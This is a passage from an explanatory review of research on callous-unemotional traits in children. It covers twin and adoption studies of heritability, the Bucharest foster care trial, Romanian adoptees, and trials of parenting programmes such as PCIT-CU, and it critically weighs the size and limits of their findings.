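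Researchers can also study why a high-scoring group differs from the average, rather than why children in general differ. Tuvblad and colleagues list an earlier study of this kind, of seven-year-olds with high levels of antisocial behaviour. Genes accounted for 81 per cent of the group's difference from average when the children also had high CU traits, but only 30 per cent when they did not. This well-known contrast suggests that similar misconduct can have different origins, but the estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of 50 to 112 per cent and −10 to 70 per cent. At age 9 the corresponding estimates were closer together, at 75 and 53 per cent.

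### Genetic influence on change

If genes only kept children's CU traits stable, any change in those traits would have to come from experience. Takahashi and colleagues tested this with the four rounds of ratings from 8,958 twin pairs. Their model used all the available ratings for each child to estimate a starting level and a slope, the rate at which the score rose or fell between ages 7 and 16. They then applied the twin method to both the starting levels and the slopes.

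The starting level was 76.5 per cent heritable. This is higher than the estimate for any single age because random errors partly cancel out across several ratings. The slope was 43.6 per cent heritable, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 62 per cent. Nonshared environment accounted for 43.2 per cent of the differences in slope.

Most of the genetic influence on change (40.2 of 43.6 points) was separate from the genetic influence on the starting level. In a related analysis, genetic influences present at 7 accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences between children at 16, while influences that had not appeared at 7, 9 or 12 accounted for 36 per cent. A child's DNA stays the same, but some genes may begin to matter only as the brain matures or when the child meets a new situation, such as secondary school.

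A decline in callousness can therefore be partly genetic. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that children may need repeated help suited to their age, because new influences keep appearing. This inference is reasonable, but they did not study any treatment.

### Anxiety and the two variants

If the theory of primary and secondary CU traits is right, heritability should fall as anxiety rises, and twin studies can test this.

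An earlier study of the British cohort, which Tomlinson and colleagues describe, found little sign of this. Among seven-year-olds in the top tenth for CU traits, heritability was 75 per cent in the 627 whose teachers rated them low in anxiety and 66 per cent in the 119 rated high, a difference that could easily be chance.

In January 2026 Tomlinson and colleagues published a more powerful test. They let the genetic and environmental influences vary continuously with anxiety instead of dividing the children into two groups. They began with 1,196 twins aged 6 to 11 from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan, then repeated the analysis in 13,486 seven-year-olds from the British cohort. Mothers supplied nearly all the ratings.

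In both samples, nonshared environmental influence grew as anxiety increased. In the British sample, genetic influence also shrank, though by less. In the published coefficients, the genetic part was about 0.76 and the nonshared part 0.12 among the least anxious children, so genes accounted for 87 per cent of the differences. Halfway up the anxiety scale, the two parts were 0.58 and 0.60, and the genetic share fell to 49 per cent, mostly because the nonshared part grew.

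The evidence that genetic influence declines is weak. In Michigan, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. In the British sample, it appeared only when the model left out shared environment or held it constant. When the researchers let shared environment vary with anxiety too, genetic influence rose with anxiety instead of falling. They attribute the reversal to instability, because shared environment had so little influence overall. They also call the fuller model's advantage in fit slight, but it beat the simpler model by 131 points on a standard index where a gap of ten is usually strong evidence. If the fuller model is right, shared environment is the largest influence on CU traits in the least anxious children, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

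The growth of nonshared influence is better established, since it appeared in both samples and in both versions of the British model. The researchers did not find it when they ran the same test on disruptive behaviour in general in the Michigan sample. It is less clear what the growth means, because they had no measure of trauma, and violence that affects both twins equally would count as shared environment. Mothers may also find anxious children harder to read, which would increase the measurement error included in the nonshared estimate.

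Parenting may similarly alter the balance between genetic and environmental influences. Perlstein, Hawes and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic versus environmental influences on callous–unemotional traits in preadolescence*, studied 772 twin pairs and found stronger nonshared environmental influence among children who felt less accepted by their parents. The heritability of CU traits evidently depends partly on how the children in the sample live.

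### Children adopted at birth

Adoption separates genes from upbringing, which parents usually supply together. If children resemble biological parents who did not raise them, genes are a likely reason, although the mother's health and drug use in pregnancy can also contribute. Shared genes cannot explain a correlation between adoptive parents' behaviour and their children's traits.

The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 American children placed with adoptive families at a median age of two days. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour* (Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues, 2018) used its data to trace one route by which children might inherit callousness. Within six months of the birth, biological mothers filled in a questionnaire about their own fearfulness. When the children were 18 months old, researchers visited the adoptive homes, showed each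 child a scary toy dragon, and filmed the child's response for two minutes. A child who walked up and touched the dragon scored high on fearlessness. The adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months.

Children whose biological mothers were less fearful tended to be less afraid of the dragon, and the less fearful children showed more callous behaviour nine months later. This held after the researchers controlled for callous behaviour at 18 months, problems during pregnancy and birth, and contact between the two families. This fits Frick's account of how a fearless temperament can hold back guilt and empathy.

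The visitors also filmed the adoptive mothers during a three-minute clean-up task and counted remarks such as "good job" and "thanks for picking that up". When mothers gave little praise, each extra point of fearlessness predicted a callous-behaviour score 0.09 higher. With average praise the increase was 0.05, and with a lot of praise it was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Adoptive fathers' praise did not change the link between fearlessness and callous behaviour in this way.

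Praise did not weaken the link between the biological mother's fearlessness and the child's, but fearlessness was less likely to lead to callousness in children who were praised. A child raised by a warm mother may therefore be just as fearless but still learn to care when another child cries.

An earlier analysis of the same families had linked antisocial behaviour in biological mothers to callous behaviour in the children they had placed for adoption. Waller and colleagues report that praise from adoptive mothers also weakened that link. But it did not weaken the link between callous behaviour and a second inherited risk, the biological mother's low warmth towards other people.

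These findings are encouraging, but the effect was small. Adding the interactions with praise to the model raised the share of variation in callous behaviour it explained from 34 to 36 per cent. The adoptive families were mostly well off, few of the children had serious problems, and the study did not randomly assign mothers to praise more. The children were toddlers whose callousness was only beginning to appear, so the study is better evidence that warmth can help prevent the traits than that it can reverse them in a ten-year-old.

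### Identical twins whom parents treat differently

Studies of identical twins address the same question in families where parents raise their own children. Researchers subtract one twin's score for parental harshness from the other's, do the same for CU traits, and test whether the two differences are correlated.

*Maternal expressed emotion predicts children's antisocial behavior* (2004) applied this design to 565 pairs of five-year-olds and found more antisocial behaviour in the twin who received more negativity and less warmth from the mother. According to the University of Michigan's *Antisocial behaviors in children linked to parenting*, the twin study that linked CU traits to harsher treatment covered 227 pairs aged 6 to 11, and parents rated both their own behaviour and the children's. A mother who was annoyed with one twin that week might have reported being harsher with him and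 also rated him as colder.

*Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) could test for this problem because it used reports from mothers, fathers and the twins, who were 109 identical pairs, mostly teenagers, from the same Michigan project. When mothers reported both their own harshness and the twins' CU traits, differences between twins in the harshness they received correlated at 0.35 with differences in their traits. When mothers reported their own harshness and fathers rated the traits, the correlation was 0.41, so one parent's mood cannot be the whole explanation. But when the twins reported their mother's harshness and she rated their traits, the correlation was only 0.13, which could be chance.

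Parents may agree about which twin is difficult and treat that twin accordingly. The design rules out genetic differences between the twins as a cause, but not differences in behaviour that began with an illness or a bad year at school. Dotterer and colleagues note that the follow-up study of twins that found no later effect of harsh parenting ran from age 7 to 12. Luke Hyde, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that the study of 227 pairs "convincingly shows" that parenting contributes to the traits. That claim is too strong for a study that measured parenting and the traits at the same time. The adoption study supports his view better, because its observers recorded praise months before the mothers rated callousness.

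Twin-difference studies also miss some effects of parenting. If a mother is equally warm to both twins and both become kinder as a result, subtracting one twin's score from the other's hides the benefit.

### Why heritable does not mean fixed

Heritability measures how much genes account for differences between children under their current conditions, not how the children would respond to new ones. If a programme lowered every child's CU score by three points, the spread of scores and the correlations between twins would stay the same. Heritability would therefore still be 60 per cent, even though every child had improved.

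Phenylketonuria shows that a genetic condition can also be highly treatable. A child who inherits two faulty copies of a particular gene cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein in foods such as milk and meat. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain, usually causing severe intellectual disability. Among children who all eat ordinary food, genes account for almost all of the difference between those who develop this disability and those who do not. Hospitals now test newborns for the condition. Children who start a low-phenylalanine diet within weeks, and keep to it, generally grow up with normal or nearly normal intelligence, even though their genes have not changed.

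Phenylketonuria shows that treatment is possible in principle, but CU traits are a harder case. Phenylketonuria has one main genetic cause and doctors know to limit phenylalanine, whereas CU traits probably involve many genes and nobody has found a comparable target for treatment. High heritability also gives some reason to doubt that ordinary differences between homes have large effects of their own, since those effects would account for more of the variation in CU traits.

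A rough calculation gives the possible effect of improving a child's surroundings. At age 7, genes accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in mothers' ratings. The questionnaire's reliability of 0.75 suggests that about 25 per cent was measurement error, which leaves around 15 per cent for environmental influences. The square root of 0.15 is 0.39, so if these influences simply add to those of genes, moving a child from average surroundings to surroundings better than about 84 per cent of those in the study would lower the child's score by 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on the 14-point scale. By the usual convention, that is a small-to-medium effect. A programme could do more if it gave children something that ordinary homes rarely provide, as the diet for phenylketonuria does.

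## Children moved from orphanages to foster care

Twin and adoption studies mostly compare children from a fairly ordinary range of homes, so they provide little evidence about children who have no family, or about what happens when those children join one. Researchers have studied this in children who moved from Romanian orphanages to families. In one project, the researchers chose at random which children would move.

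### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 in six institutions for young children. Parents had abandoned these children at or soon after birth, and each caregiver looked after too many of them to give any child much attention. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, the researchers screened 187 children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew the other 136 names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to "care as usual". The children were about 22 months old on average.

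Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the researchers and Romanian officials recruited 56 foster families. Social workers, regularly advised by American clinicians, supported the families and encouraged the foster parents to commit to the child as a parent would. The social workers also helped them understand how life in an institution might have shaped the child's behaviour. For example, a toddler who bumped his head and made no sound might have learned that nobody came when he cried.

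Children assigned to care as usual did not all grow up in orphanages. After random assignment, child protection authorities decided where the children lived, and the researchers kept no child in an institution for the study. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the two groups had spent from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. By 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group had moved to families. In the foster care group, 37 of the 65 children with follow-up data had left their original foster family by the last assessment, at 16 to 18.

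The researchers still analysed every child as a member of the group they were randomly assigned to, a method called intention to treat. This keeps the comparison fair, because the children who moved later may have differed from those who stayed. But it also means the trial compares early foster care with a mixture of long institutional stays and later family placements, so it probably understates the benefit of a family over an institution.

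### CU traits at age 12

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) measured CU traits at an average age of 12.75 years in 95 of the 136 children in the trial and in 50 Romanian children who had never lived in an institution. The children who had lived in an institution had higher CU traits than those who had not. Boys assigned to foster care had significantly lower CU traits than boys assigned to care as usual.

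*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports further results from the same trial. With boys and girls combined, the two groups' scores on the parent version of the ICU did not differ significantly. But children in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely as those in foster care to score above a high cut-off.

That large ratio probably depends on very few children. The cut-off was two standard deviations above the sample's average. If scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 145 children would exceed it. Real scores are lopsided, so there may have been several more. If seven children in care as usual and one in foster care were above the cut-off, one more high-scoring foster child would halve the ratio.

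The number of children counted as having elevated CU traits also depends on the cut-off. Kemp, Frick and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cutoff Scores for the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU)*, found that different methods produce a range of cut-offs. Pasalich and colleagues use Kemp and colleagues' cut-off of 21 for parents' ratings in the community, and by that standard the average child in the trial had elevated CU traits. Hardly any child did by the stricter cut-off, and a history of institutional care did not predict which children scored above it. The average scores are a better guide to the effect of foster care.

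### How much weight the result in boys can bear

Foster care may still have had an effect on girls, even though the study found no overall difference. With 95 children in two roughly equal groups, researchers can reliably distinguish a difference from chance only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit for everyone.

The comparison among boys was smaller still. In *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019) analysed data from the same trial at age 12, with 27 boys in care as usual and 24 in foster care. With groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because an effect is more likely to reach significance when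 chance has inflated it.

The result may still be real, because boys generally score higher on CU traits and so have more room to improve. But across five kinds of psychiatric symptoms, the effect of foster care did not differ significantly by sex, and girls gained more in IQ than boys did. Without a second trial, it is hard to know whether foster care protects boys in particular from callousness.

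Thirty per cent of the children in the original draw had no CU score, which adds some doubt. *Effects of institutional rearing and foster care on psychopathology* followed up 110 children from the draw at age 12, so at least 15 took part in that round but were missing from the CU analysis. In the long-term analysis of other outcomes, missing data were unrelated to the child's group or to the measures taken at the start. That is reassuring, but with only about 25 boys in each group, the result could have changed noticeably if three or four very callous boys were missing from the foster care group.

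The adults who filled in the questionnaires also knew where the child lived, so random assignment does not rule out bias in their answers. A foster mother who has raised a boy for ten years may describe him more generously than institution staff would.

### Comforting a distressed child

Humphreys and colleagues also tried to identify which part of foster care made the difference. Earlier in the trial, observers had rated how warm each caregiver was and how well the caregiver responded when the child was distressed. A caregiver can rate high on either measure and low on the other. For example, an affectionate foster mother may go on cooking while a toddler cries over a pinched finger.

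Boys assigned to foster care tended to have caregivers who were more responsive to their distress, and boys with more responsive caregivers had lower CU traits years later. This responsiveness statistically accounted for at least part of foster care's effect on boys' CU traits, but caregivers' warmth did not. *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous-unemotional traits* suggests that children may learn empathy partly by imitating an adult who responds to their distress. It cites an earlier study of six- to eight-year-olds in which mothers' sensitivity to distress, but not their warmth, was associated with greater empathy in the children.

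Warmth still matters. *Positive parenting reduces risk of callous-unemotional traits*, an article from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, describes research by Wright and colleagues in which warmth and sensitivity could each make up for a lack of the other. Low sensitivity was associated with CU traits only when warmth was also low.

The Bucharest researchers randomly assigned children to foster care, but not to more or less responsive foster parents. A boy who cried readily and calmed down when held may have prompted his foster mother to comfort him more, and may also have been less likely to become callous whoever raised him. The finding about responsiveness is a good lead for treatment, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of foster care itself.

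### What else foster care changed

The trial's other outcomes help show which kinds of harm were reduced by placement in a family. The table gives the average difference between the groups, in standard deviations, over all follow-ups from 30 months to 16–18 years, so the figures can be read much like d.

| Outcome | Foster care group compared with care as usual | 95 per cent confidence interval |
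|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher | 0.16 to 0.63 higher |
| Physical growth | 0.28 higher | 0.07 to 0.48 higher |
| Reactive attachment disorder symptoms | 0.61 lower | 0.39 to 0.81 lower |
| Disinhibited social engagement symptoms | 0.35 lower | 0.15 to 0.56 lower |
| Internalising problems, such as anxiety | 0.22 lower | 0.03 to 0.42 lower |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | 0.15 lower | 0.32 lower to 0.05 higher |
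| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms | 0.05 lower | 0.24 lower to 0.15 higher |

Children with reactive attachment disorder rarely seek comfort or respond to it, while those with disinhibited social engagement disorder approach strangers as if they knew them. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, which may overlap with what the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU) measures in these children. Pasalich and colleagues describe a clinical study of 20 children with attachment problems. All 15 who had both disorders showed significant callous-unemotional traits, and none of the five with only the disinhibited disorder did. Some of the apparent callousness in children from institutions may therefore be withdrawal from caregivers who didn't respond when they cried.

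Foster care reduced externalising problems, but the effect was close to zero in the early years and reached a medium size only in adolescence, so a follow-up that stopped at age 4 would have missed it. Wade and colleagues found a possible reason for the delay. In the care-as-usual group, children who had experienced more stressful events by age 12 had more externalising problems at 16, even after adjusting for earlier problems. In the foster care group, stressful events made no clear difference.

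The benefits also lasted. Support from the project ended when the children were 54 months old, about eight years before CU traits were measured, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the benefits extended to irritability, a related tendency, at 16. But many of the children were still with their foster families, so this does not show that the gains would survive a return to poor care. By adolescence, children who had stayed with their original foster family had fewer psychiatric symptoms than those who had left, by 0.25 standard deviations. Difficult behaviour may have caused some of the moves, though the two groups had looked similar at the start.

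Children moved from orphanages to foster care generally remained at greater risk of psychiatric problems than children without such a history, Mark Wade told Reuters Health in comments published in HMP Global Learning Network's *Foster Care May Curb Mental Health Problems*.

### Romanian children adopted into British families

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania before they were three and a half. All but 21 had lived in institutions. The study compared them with 52 British-born children adopted within Britain before six months of age, none of whom had suffered deprivation. The children were not randomly assigned, but their adoptive homes were generally stable and had passed official checks.

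Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, measured callous-unemotional traits with the ICU shortly after the children turned 15. They compared the top fifth of scorers with the rest and found no significant difference in how long the two groups had spent in institutions. The p-value was 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 per cent of the time. The sample was small and the result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, so it is poor evidence that the length of deprivation does not matter.

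Of the 22 fully assessed adolescents whose parents' ratings put them in the top fifth for callous-unemotional traits, 19 did not have conduct disorder. Kumsta and colleagues rightly conclude that the traits can occur without it. They also report no significant association between the two. Conduct disorder occurred in 3 of the 22 high scorers (14 per cent) and 4 of the 98 others (4 per cent), and with only seven cases in all, the study could easily have missed a real link.

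Kumsta and colleagues suggest that a protective family may stop CU traits from turning into bad behaviour. If so, adoption improved these children's conduct more than their disposition. Kumsta and colleagues also suggest that deprivation may produce a different kind of callousness, which genes influence little. This kind does not fit neatly into the secondary variant either, because the children with high CU scores had no more anxiety disorders than the others.

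The effects of early deprivation fade at different rates. A review of non-randomized studies, cited in the long-term analysis of the Bucharest trial, found that children who left institutions recovered substantially in cognition and physical growth but not in social and emotional functioning. In the British study, some adoptees were still overfamiliar with strangers at 23, and they had higher CU traits than the other adoptees. From the published results, Pasalich and colleagues estimate that adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions averaged 29.4 on the parent-rated ICU at that age. No cut-off exists for parents' ratings of adults, but this is well above the 21 that marks elevated traits in younger people. About 20 years in a family had evidently not brought the average down to a low level.

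### Is there a sensitive period?

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a stronger or more lasting effect than it would at another age. For example, a baby born with dense cataracts needs surgery within months because the brain learns to use the eyes early. The same operation at age ten restores much less sight.

To find a sensitive period for CU traits, researchers would have to give similar children the same good care at different ages, including some well past the supposed period. Neither Romanian study did this. The Bucharest foster parents took in every child by 33 months of age, and the British families by 42 months. In the British study, a child adopted at 30 months had also spent longer in deprivation than one adopted at 6 months, so researchers cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of duration. People who train language models can avoid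 this problem by presenting the same data early or late in training.

Within the narrow range of placement ages in Bucharest, children placed earlier had higher IQs. For cognitive, physical and brain measures combined, however, the advantage of earlier placement shrank from 0.23 standard deviations at 42 months to 0.09 at 16 years, when it could have been due to chance. Children placed earlier also had fewer psychiatric symptoms in early childhood, but not later. Wade and colleagues describe other work from the trial that found nearly normal bodily responses to stress in the foster children, especially those who had moved before the age of two. A sensitive period for the stress response is therefore plausible. The evidence neither shows nor rules out a sensitive period for CU traits.

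### Prevention or repair

When the Bucharest results came out, the New Orleans radio station WWNO reported in *Tulane Study Highlights Value of Quality Foster Care* (2015) that good foster care can "help reverse damage". Humphreys and colleagues instead wrote that such help can "prevent the onset" of CU traits. Prevention keeps a child who would have become callous from doing so, whereas repair makes a child who is already callous less so.

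The trial cannot fully show whether foster care prevented CU traits or reversed them, because nobody measured the traits before the children were randomly assigned. The youngest children were about six months old, too young to show a meaningful lack of guilt, so for them foster care probably worked by prevention. The oldest were over two and a half, and researchers can already measure callous behaviour at that age, so foster care may have reversed an early pattern in some of them. Still, most of the children were under two, and prevention better describes the trial as a whole.

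Moving to foster care was also an unusually favourable case for changing a child's development. The institution was the main cause of harm, and foster care replaced it with something better. The child gained new adults, a new home and a new daily routine, around the clock and often for years. The case is less favourable for a fearless eight-year-old who has always lived with his parents. His temperament would stay with him in any home, his habits are older, and a parenting programme changes only part of his surroundings for a few hours a week. But researchers can measure his CU traits before treatment begins and see whether they fall.

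## Trials of parenting programmes for young children

The usual treatment for a young child with conduct problems is parent management training, in which parents learn to praise and reward good behaviour, set clear limits and respond consistently when the child breaks them. Most programmes also teach time-out, in which the child sits alone for a few minutes without toys or attention. Many children behave better afterwards, but for years clinicians doubted that the training could help children with high CU traits much.

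### Why these children seemed resistant to treatment

Part of the doubt comes from a study of 56 boys aged 4 to 8 with oppositional defiant disorder, a lasting pattern of anger, arguing and defiance. David Hawes and Mark Dadds trained the boys' parents and compared boys with high and low CU traits. According to *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct*, the boys with high CU traits were doing worse six months after treatment, even though their families had received more sessions.

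The two groups differed mainly in how they responded to discipline. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen (2021) report in *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* that boys with high CU traits improved as much as the others when their parents learned to encourage good behaviour. When parents learned to use mild punishments, boys whose traits stayed high improved far less. According to Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2019) in *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, parents of boys with high CU traits also found time-out less effective than other parents did, but found rewards just as effective.

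The usual explanation is that children with CU traits are less sensitive to punishment. Time-out works only if the child dislikes it and connects it with what he did, and a fearless boy may not much mind sitting alone. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory of why these children may also fail to make the connection. Suppose a boy pushes another child over and takes his toy. He enjoys the toy at once, and the time-out comes later. If he notices only the reward, and overlooks both the crying child and the punishment, he learns that pushing gets him what he wants and will do it again.

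This theory is plausible but incomplete. Many children with conduct problems and no CU traits also learn poorly from punishment. A summer treatment programme enrolled children aged 6 to 13, most of whom had both conduct problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The children with high CU traits made less progress in social skills and problem solving, which depend little on punishment.

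*Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits* recounts that some researchers took early genetic results to mean that treatments aimed at parenting would work less well for these children. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen cite an influential review in which 18 of 20 studies found poorer outcomes in young people with high CU traits. But many of those studies took place in residential or correctional institutions, and some hardly described the treatment, so they are weak evidence about how a four-year-old would respond when the parents attend a good programme.

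### Pooled results from 60 studies

In 2023, Samantha Perlstein and three colleagues tested this pessimistic view in two meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Theirs covered 60 studies with 9,405 participants. The average age was 10, so the results include many adolescents.

In the first analysis, disruptive behaviour fell by 1.08 standard deviations in children with CU traits and by 1.01 in children without them, practically the same amount. But the children with CU traits began treatment 1.18 standard deviations worse than the others and ended it 0.73 worse. Perlstein says on a podcast from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH) that these children improved but "weren't catching up". The confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap widely (0.57 to 1.80 at the start and 0.43 to 1.04 at the end), so the fall from 1.18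 to 0.73 is not clear evidence that they were.

This pattern can make a treatment that worked look as if it failed. A boy who goes from 20 outbursts a week to 10 has improved as much as a boy who goes from 14 to 4, but only the second is now easy to live with. McMahon, Goulter and Frick (2021), in *Moderators of Psychosocial Intervention Response for Children and Adolescents with Conduct Problems*, suggest that CU traits may predict how severe a child's problems will be after treatment without making the treatment less effective. They add that few randomised trials have tested this and the results conflict. In some studies, children with CU traits improved more than other children.

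Perlstein and her colleagues' second analysis compared treated children with control groups to see whether treatment reduced the traits themselves. Across all the studies, treatment had no clear effect, but it had a small one in some groups of studies.

| Studies | Reduction in CU traits, in standard deviations | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Treatment included parenting | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
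| Parents rated the traits | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Higher-quality studies | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Studies outside the United States | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.32 |

An effect of 0.21 is about two points on the 72-point ICU, if scores vary as widely as they did among the young children in the Sydney trial described below. Few parents or teachers would notice such a small change in one child. The larger effect in the better studies is encouraging, because weak studies usually exaggerate what a treatment can do. But the second and third rows probably include many of the same studies, and programmes that train parents often rely on those parents to rate the child. It is therefore hard to tell how much the children changed and how much their parents' view of them did.

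### Two trials with much larger falls

Two randomised trials reported falls several times as large. *Effects of a Parenting Intervention on Features of Psychopathy in Children* (McDonald, Dodson and colleagues, 2011) tested Project Support with 66 families from domestic violence shelters, each with a child aged 4 to 9 who had serious conduct problems. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen report that psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations in the treated group, and that the reduction was still 0.89 after 20 months.

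The other trial enrolled 209 Israeli children aged 3 to 5 whose preschool teachers had noticed conduct problems. Mothers and fathers attended 14 group sessions together. The programme also aimed to help parents and children control their reactions. The children's CU scores fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least a year.

Much of the disagreement with the meta-analysis may come from a difference in methods. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen present 0.95 and 0.85 as changes from before treatment to after it, whereas Perlstein and her colleagues measured the difference between treated children and controls. If treated children's scores fell by 0.85 and untreated children's fell by 0.5 over the same months, the treatment would have added only 0.35. Children who have just left a violent home are especially likely to improve somewhat without treatment.

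The trials also differed from the average study in ways that could make a real effect larger. Both programmes worked mainly with the parents of young children, while the pooled estimate includes adolescents and treatments that left parents out. Project Support measured features of psychopathy in general, which cover more than CU traits and may be easier to change. It also included only 66 families, so chance could have inflated its result.

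A larger set of trials from Norway gives some idea of which kind of help works. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen describe an analysis of three randomised trials with 550 families of children aged 3 to 12. One trial tested a short parenting course, another a longer programme called Parent Management Training – Oregon, and the third social skills training that school or kindergarten staff gave to the child alone. CU traits improved after both parenting programmes but not after the social skills training. Six months later, only the longer parenting programme still had a significant effect.

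In the Norwegian analysis, CU traits improved where parents became warmer and used more praise, and a reduction in harsh discipline made no difference. But in Project Support, the traits fell where mothers became less harsh and more consistent. The findings may differ because the families did, since a child who has lived with violence may gain more from calm and predictable discipline. Researchers did not randomly assign parents to change only one of these habits in either study, so both explanations are tentative.

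### How PCIT-CU works

Most parenting programmes were not designed with CU traits in mind, so Eva Kimonis and her colleagues at the University of New South Wales adapted Parent-Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT), in which a parent and child play together while a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through an earpiece. Their version, PCIT-CU, changes both phases of the standard therapy and adds a third. Each phase has one session for the parent alone and six with the child, for a total of 21 hour-long sessions.

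In the first phase, the child leads the play. The parent learns to praise specific actions ("thank you for passing me the blue brick"), repeat what the child says, copy and describe what he is doing, and show enjoyment. PCIT-CU replaces general enjoyment with deliberate expressions of warmth, so the therapist might prompt a mother to soften her voice, smile or put a hand on her son's shoulder. This is meant to build the kind of relationship that seems to help a fearless child develop a conscience.

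The parent takes the lead in the second phase. Standard PCIT teaches a fixed time-out procedure for disobedience and serious rule-breaking. PCIT-CU keeps the procedure but adds rewards chosen for the individual child, because a child who doesn't respond to time-out may still want to earn rewards. In an example from Child Mags' *Bad Boys and Mean Girls*, a child earns a token for using "gentle hands" with siblings and friends, and later exchanges tokens for a reward from a menu.

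The third phase, called Coaching and Rewarding Emotional Skills (CARES), teaches children to notice and respond to other people's distress. Children practise spotting the small facial movements that signal fear or sadness, first in photographs and later in role-play and real interactions. They learn what causes these feelings and how to help, and their parents demonstrate and reward kind responses. They also practise coping with frustration. Kimonis and colleagues placed this phase last because children should be more willing to cooperate by then.

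Kimonis and colleagues cite an earlier study of PCIT in its original form, in which the children's average age was just under four. Many children with CU traits improved enough that their conduct problems fell below the clinical range. But they still had more problems at the end than children without the traits, and their families were more likely to drop out, even after the researchers allowed for the initial severity of the problems.

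All 23 families in the first trial of PCIT-CU received the adapted treatment. Average ICU scores fell by 10.5 points from about 41 (d = 1.13), and conduct problems fell even more. Three months later, 75 per cent of the children who completed treatment no longer had clinically significant conduct problems, compared with 25 per cent of those who dropped out. This comparison is weak evidence for the treatment, since there were few dropouts and they had often left because of upheavals such as a mother's illness or a change of foster home. Because the trial had no control group, it could not show how much of the improvement PCIT-CU caused, or whether ordinary PCIT would have worked as well.

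### PCIT-CU against standard PCIT

Fleming and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised trial in Sydney of 43 families with a child aged 3 to 7 who had both conduct problems and elevated CU traits. They assigned 21 families to standard PCIT and 22 to PCIT-CU. Conduct problems and CU traits improved in both groups during treatment, with no significant difference between the groups.

The groups diverged over the next three months, as conduct problems tended to return in the standard group while the PCIT-CU group kept its gains or improved further. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations for the number of behaviours that parents considered a problem, 0.49 for disruptive behaviour overall and 0.44 for aggression. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the rewards and emotional training gave children a more lasting reason to behave well.

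There is very little evidence for that interpretation. Only the first of those differences was statistically significant, and the researchers made 21 comparisons (seven outcomes over three periods), of which about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone. The scale used to measure that difference also partly measures parents' tolerance, because a mother can stop calling whining a problem even if her son whines as much as before.

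The published figures also show that much of what the standard group lost after treatment was a lead it had gained during treatment. By the end of treatment, its aggression scores had improved by 3.7 points more than the PCIT-CU group's. It then lost 4.7 points relative to that group, so over the whole study the PCIT-CU group improved by about one point more. From the first assessment to the last, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly on any of the seven outcomes. Diagnoses did not show the fading. Among the children assessed after completing standard PCIT, the share with neither oppositional defiant disorder nor conduct disorder rose from 57 per cent at the end of treatment to 69 per cent three months later. In the PCIT-CU group, it rose from 57 to 62 per cent.

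The groups differed in other ways too. By chance, the children in standard PCIT were younger and began with higher CU scores (39 against 33) and less empathy, although the analysis adjusted for these differences. Their families also received 14 full sessions and then seven weekly phone calls of about 14 minutes, while the PCIT-CU families had seven more hours in the clinic. Even if PCIT-CU protects the gains, the extra time could be the cause.

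### Children with primary and secondary traits

PCIT-CU was designed with primary CU traits in mind, which go with low anxiety. Emotional training could be a poor fit for an anxious child who has learned to shut out other people's distress because it overwhelms him. But older theories of psychopathy predicted that the secondary, anxious form would respond better to treatment, because experience had produced it. The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman wrote in 1948 that the primary psychopath offered "virtually nothing to work with".

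*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two variants among the 45 children who had received PCIT-CU in either trial. The study classified the 17 with clinically high anxiety as secondary and the other 28 as primary. It did not measure trauma.

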